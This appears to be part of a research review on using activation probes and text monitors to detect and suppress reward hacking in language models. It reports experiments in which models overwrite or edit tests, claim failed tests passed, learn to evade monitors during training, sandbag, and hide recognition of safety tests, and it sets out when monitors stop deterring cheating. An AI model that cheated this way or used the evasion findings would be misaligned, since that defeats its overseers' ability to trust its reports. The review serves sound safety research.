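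How well a detector gives early warning of cheating depends on whether its training labels include failed attempts. If a model deletes one failing test but another still fails, a label for successful cheating marks the attempt as harmless. On problems with editable tests, activation probes and text classifiers trained on such labels scored only 0.13 to 0.65 at finding attempted cheats, compared with 0.95 to 0.998 when the labels also covered failed attempts.

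Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tracked a similar signal through the chain of thought in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The signal was strongest early and then faded in the Llama model, but grew towards the end in the Qwen model. However, they trained their classifiers to distinguish a version of each model fine-tuned on reward hacking from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. An early signal could therefore mean that the classifier had recognised the reward-hacking version, whether or not the model was going to cheat in that response.

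### Pressure that builds over several turns

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign that appears several turns before a model cheats. They suspected that models, like people, cheat more when a task is going badly. They had three models write short stories about 50 different tasks, such as tuning an old piano. In some stories the task went well and in others it went badly, but none involved reward hacking. For each model, they used the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of story as a "going badly" direction.

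They then gave the models coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so the models could pass only by cheating. For Qwen3.6-27B, they compared 48 runs in which the model cheated with 48 in which it didn't, measuring how strongly its activations pointed in the "going badly" direction. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test, this measure rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' overall size. In the runs without cheating, it rose by about 0.2 percentage points. The two groups diverged about five turns before the cheating began.

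The size of the rise distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. But the researchers counted back from a known cheat, as the neuroscientists did from button presses, which a live monitor can't do. A fixed threshold wouldn't be reliable either, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level at which cheating occurred in the other runs.

Steering with the direction changes how often Qwen cheats. On a task where it cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting the direction, scaled to a quarter of the activations' size, cut cheating to 39%. On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. Steering with a random direction did not change the rate. Subtracting twice as much ended cheating on the first task, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported failed tests as passed. Even the smaller steering strength was about ten times the natural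 rise, so the state probably accounts for only part of the cheating that happens without steering.

The results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was as high in honest failures as in runs that cheated, so a high reading was not a specific warning of cheating. Subtracting the direction still reduced that model's cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, so a state can influence an action without being a good predictor of it.

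### Signs that appear during training

Beigi and colleagues looked for warnings over a much longer period, measured in training steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on problems whose tests it could trick in three ways, and saved copies of the model during training. To test three abilities, they asked each copy whether each solution in a fixed set solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what flaw in the tests it could exploit. Two other language models graded the answers. The researchers also looked for the three abilities in the model's activations just before each answer.

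| What appears | Training step, from activations | Training step, from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Identifying how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

Sustained cheating began at about step 164. The researchers date it to the point where, at two checks in a row, at least a quarter of the model's solutions passed most of the training tests but almost none of the tests in a more complete set. Only the last sign in the table is specific to cheating, because a model that is learning to program should also get better at judging code.

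The answers predicted later cheating better than the current rate of cheating did. When a copy cheated less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions, the model cheated 37% of the time 20 steps later. When a copy cheated 15–30% of the time but did poorly on the questions, the model cheated 25% of the time 20 steps later.

The activations were less useful as a warning than they appear in the table. The researchers derived their directions from step 200, after sustained cheating had begun, so a developer would first need a training run that had gone wrong. The AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 measure how well the directions predicted the graders' scores for the model's answer, not whether the model would cheat. Removing all three directions lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on ordinary coding. It also produced more plain failures, so many of the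 prevented cheats did not become honest solutions.

These signs measure an ability to cheat, which can persist in a model that has stopped cheating. From step 180, Beigi and colleagues rewarded one copy of the model based on the complete tests instead of the flawed ones. Its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score on the three questions barely changed. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps. A high score could therefore justify continued monitoring, but an alarm based on it would have flagged a model that rarely cheated.

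### Why a penalised probe can stop working

A developer with a good probe might want to add its score to the training reward, so that the model learns to avoid whatever the probe detects. The argument that this can backfire has four steps:

1. A probe reads something that correlates with an action, not the action itself.
2. Training that rewards a low score favours any change that lowers the score.
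3. Some of these changes make the action rarer, while others only weaken the correlation.
4. The action may therefore continue after the score has fallen, and the developer has also lost the warning.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows how directly the second step can apply. If a probe gives a token the score z, its training penalty for that token is

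max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 2 gets a penalty of 3, and a token with a score of −1 or lower gets no penalty. The penalty does not measure what the model does.

Probes can fail for other reasons, which call for different remedies. A model might deliberately conceal what it is about to do, even if nobody has trained it against a probe. Developers can look for this by instructing a model to hide something and checking whether the probe still works. A probe can also become less accurate after developers update the model or give it new tasks, even if nothing favoured a low score. Developers can look for this by retesting the probe after each change. If the probe's score was part of the reward, a low score is no longer independent evidence, and developers have to check the model's behaviour some other way.

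### What worked when monitors shaped training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks in which it learns to hack without prompting. It overwrites the tests in coding problems, agrees with patients' mistaken diagnoses, and pads biographies with invented facts. In the coding task, they penalised outputs flagged by either an activation probe trained on examples from other tasks or a language model that read the output. The model learned to evade both monitors, and most runs still ended in reward hacking.

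The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they would work. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern that training can exploit.

The incentives can be worked out from their reward scheme. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flagged output loses 3. If a monitor catches a share d of cheats, cheating earns on average

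3.5 − 3d

With d at 90%, that is 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, they earn on average

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty therefore earns more reward on average at first. But cheating earns more once d falls below 75%, so a monitor can stop deterring cheating while it still catches most of it.

The researchers then varied the monitors and the training in the coding task.

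| Change | What improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Discard flagged outputs instead of penalising them | The probe kept reading the model's activations as it had before training | Some runs still cheated, and the text monitor did no better |
| Train the probe on cheating from the same task | Suppressed cheating, including in new runs | In new runs, the activations still shifted in ways that lowered the score |
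| Use a stronger language model as the monitor | It lost less accuracy during training | The stronger models had looked no better before training |
| Use easier problems | 60% of unmonitored runs cheated, compared with 100% on hard problems | Cheating still appeared, on average 70 steps later |
| Increase the penalty | Fewer runs cheated | With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers |

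Discarding an output probably protects the probe because it gives the model less information about what lowers the score. Keeping a second monitor out of training is only a partial safeguard. When the model learned to evade one text monitor, three others that were not used in training lost about 30 to 34 points of accuracy.

For the medical questions, combining several of these changes reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, with either monitor. For biographies, the improved text monitor cut hacking by 86 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model changed. Wong and colleagues tested a single small model that wrote no chain of thought. They report that no method fully prevented hacking without some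 loss of performance.

Jiang and colleagues had more success using a probe as a penalty. They gave each passing solution a reward of 1 minus λψ, where ψ is the probe's score between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, a cheat with a probe score of 1 still receives a reward of 0.5, more than an honest failure. About 81% of passing solutions were cheats at that setting, the same as without a penalty. With λ = 2 or 10, the share fell from 82–91% to between 1% and 5%. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so the model had not just learned to hide its cheating. The probe also remained accurate on the model after this training.

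This may be because Jiang and colleagues trained their probe on tens of thousands of shortcuts by the same model in the same kind of task, while the probe that failed for Wong and colleagues was trained on other tasks. When Wong and colleagues used examples from the coding task, their probe also suppressed cheating. Jiang and colleagues trained for only 120 to 360 steps and warn that longer training or a stronger model might defeat the probe.

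Another option is to refit the probe as the model changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models quickly evaded fixed probes and kept the unwanted behaviour. When the researchers updated the probes after every training step, the models became less harmful and more honest, and a newly trained probe could still recover the property it targeted from their activations about as well as before. But the models did not always change as a developer might expect. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish instead of refusing.

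These experiments mostly use probes that evaluate a whole response. They don't show whether forecasts made before the response would remain accurate after the same training.

### Concealment and unspoken knowledge

Deliberate concealment requires a model to control its own activations, and the evidence for such control is modest so far. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Models told not to think about the word represented it less strongly than models told to think about it, but still more strongly than usual. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), which examines whether such control is a concern for monitoring, also describes it as limited. The people who tried to shrink their readiness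 potentials did no better. Models have more control over what they write, and OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could evade monitors of its written reasoning when instructed to.

A model can also leave something out of what it writes without trying to hide it. Developers worry especially about models that recognise safety tests, because such a model may behave well only while being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the older one. But unprompted, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

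To check whether activations reveal that a model has recognised a test, researchers need to know when it does so. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. The symbol almost disappeared when they told the model that it was not being tested, so it did depend on how the model interpreted its situation. They then used activations from just before the reasoning began to try to predict whether the symbol would appear.

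They tried three kinds of reader, all built on the original model without knowledge of the symbol. The first was a set of ten linear probes. The second, the Jacobian Lens, translates an activation into the words it makes more likely. The third, an Activation Oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each on four sets of prompts.

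| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The best probe's median was only 0.66, and on two of the four sets it did no better than guessing. Even its highest score is doubtful, because on BBH the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A probe could therefore do well there by detecting the wording.

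The low scores may understate what the activations contain. The researchers fitted the probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, and such retraining can make a probe less accurate. A probe fitted to the retrained model might do better, but it could learn to predict the symbol instead of the recognition behind it. A safety team looking for unspoken recognition in a real model would have no symbol to train on, so the test resembles the problem the team would face.

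*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words. For sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 on these models, compared with 0.89 when the text contained evidence of the behaviour. For biased answers, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74. Probes can therefore fail when the text contains no evidence for a text monitor to detect, which is when a safety team most needs them.

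### When the model or its tasks change

Companies regularly update their models, and a probe trained on the old version may misread the new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models and tested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases when the model's numbers were stored less precisely to save memory, but in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning. AUROC fell most for probes that detect personal information and least for probes that detect requests a model should refuse.

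Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information had usually moved within the activations instead of disappearing. Duan also repaired the probes without new labels, by running the same texts through both versions of each model and learning a mapping between their activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

However, an alarm can fail even when its AUROC is stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. In the worst of 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of them. With 999,900 harmless actions, as in the first section's example, that increase would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

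A uniform shift in scores can raise the false positive rate without changing the AUROC. If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, the threshold that 1% of them exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If every harmless score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. If harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, their ranking against harmless ones stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

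The company can correct the false-alarm rate with little effort if it has kept a set of harmless prompts. It can run them through the new model and choose a new threshold, which brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study. The company has to protect those prompts from tampering. Repairing the ranking doesn't remove the need for a new threshold. Shire and Kim tried two mappings like Duan's, and one of them preserved the AUROC but left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case they tested.

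A probe can also transfer badly because the monitored model didn't write the text it was trained on. Real examples of a model's misconduct are rare, so researchers often have the model read misconduct written by people or other models. The blog post *testing few shot coup probes* compared examples written by the model itself with examples written by others, using models with a planted bad habit. When a probe could read only the first five tokens of a response, training it on five harmless and five malicious examples of the model's own writing worked better than adding hundreds of malicious examples written by others. When it could read the whole response, examples written by others were enough for a perfect score in one of the tests. Text from other writers therefore seems most likely to mislead a probe at the start of a response, which is the part an early warning would have to rely on.

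Synthetic examples can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) found in tests on spam and honesty that adding examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

A probe trained on many examples of the monitored model's own behaviour may still fail on a new task. The best activation probe from *HACKTRACE* had an AUROC of 0.987 on the original problems but only 0.634 on a different coding test. Another design, which had scored slightly lower on the original problems, reached 0.917 on the new test.
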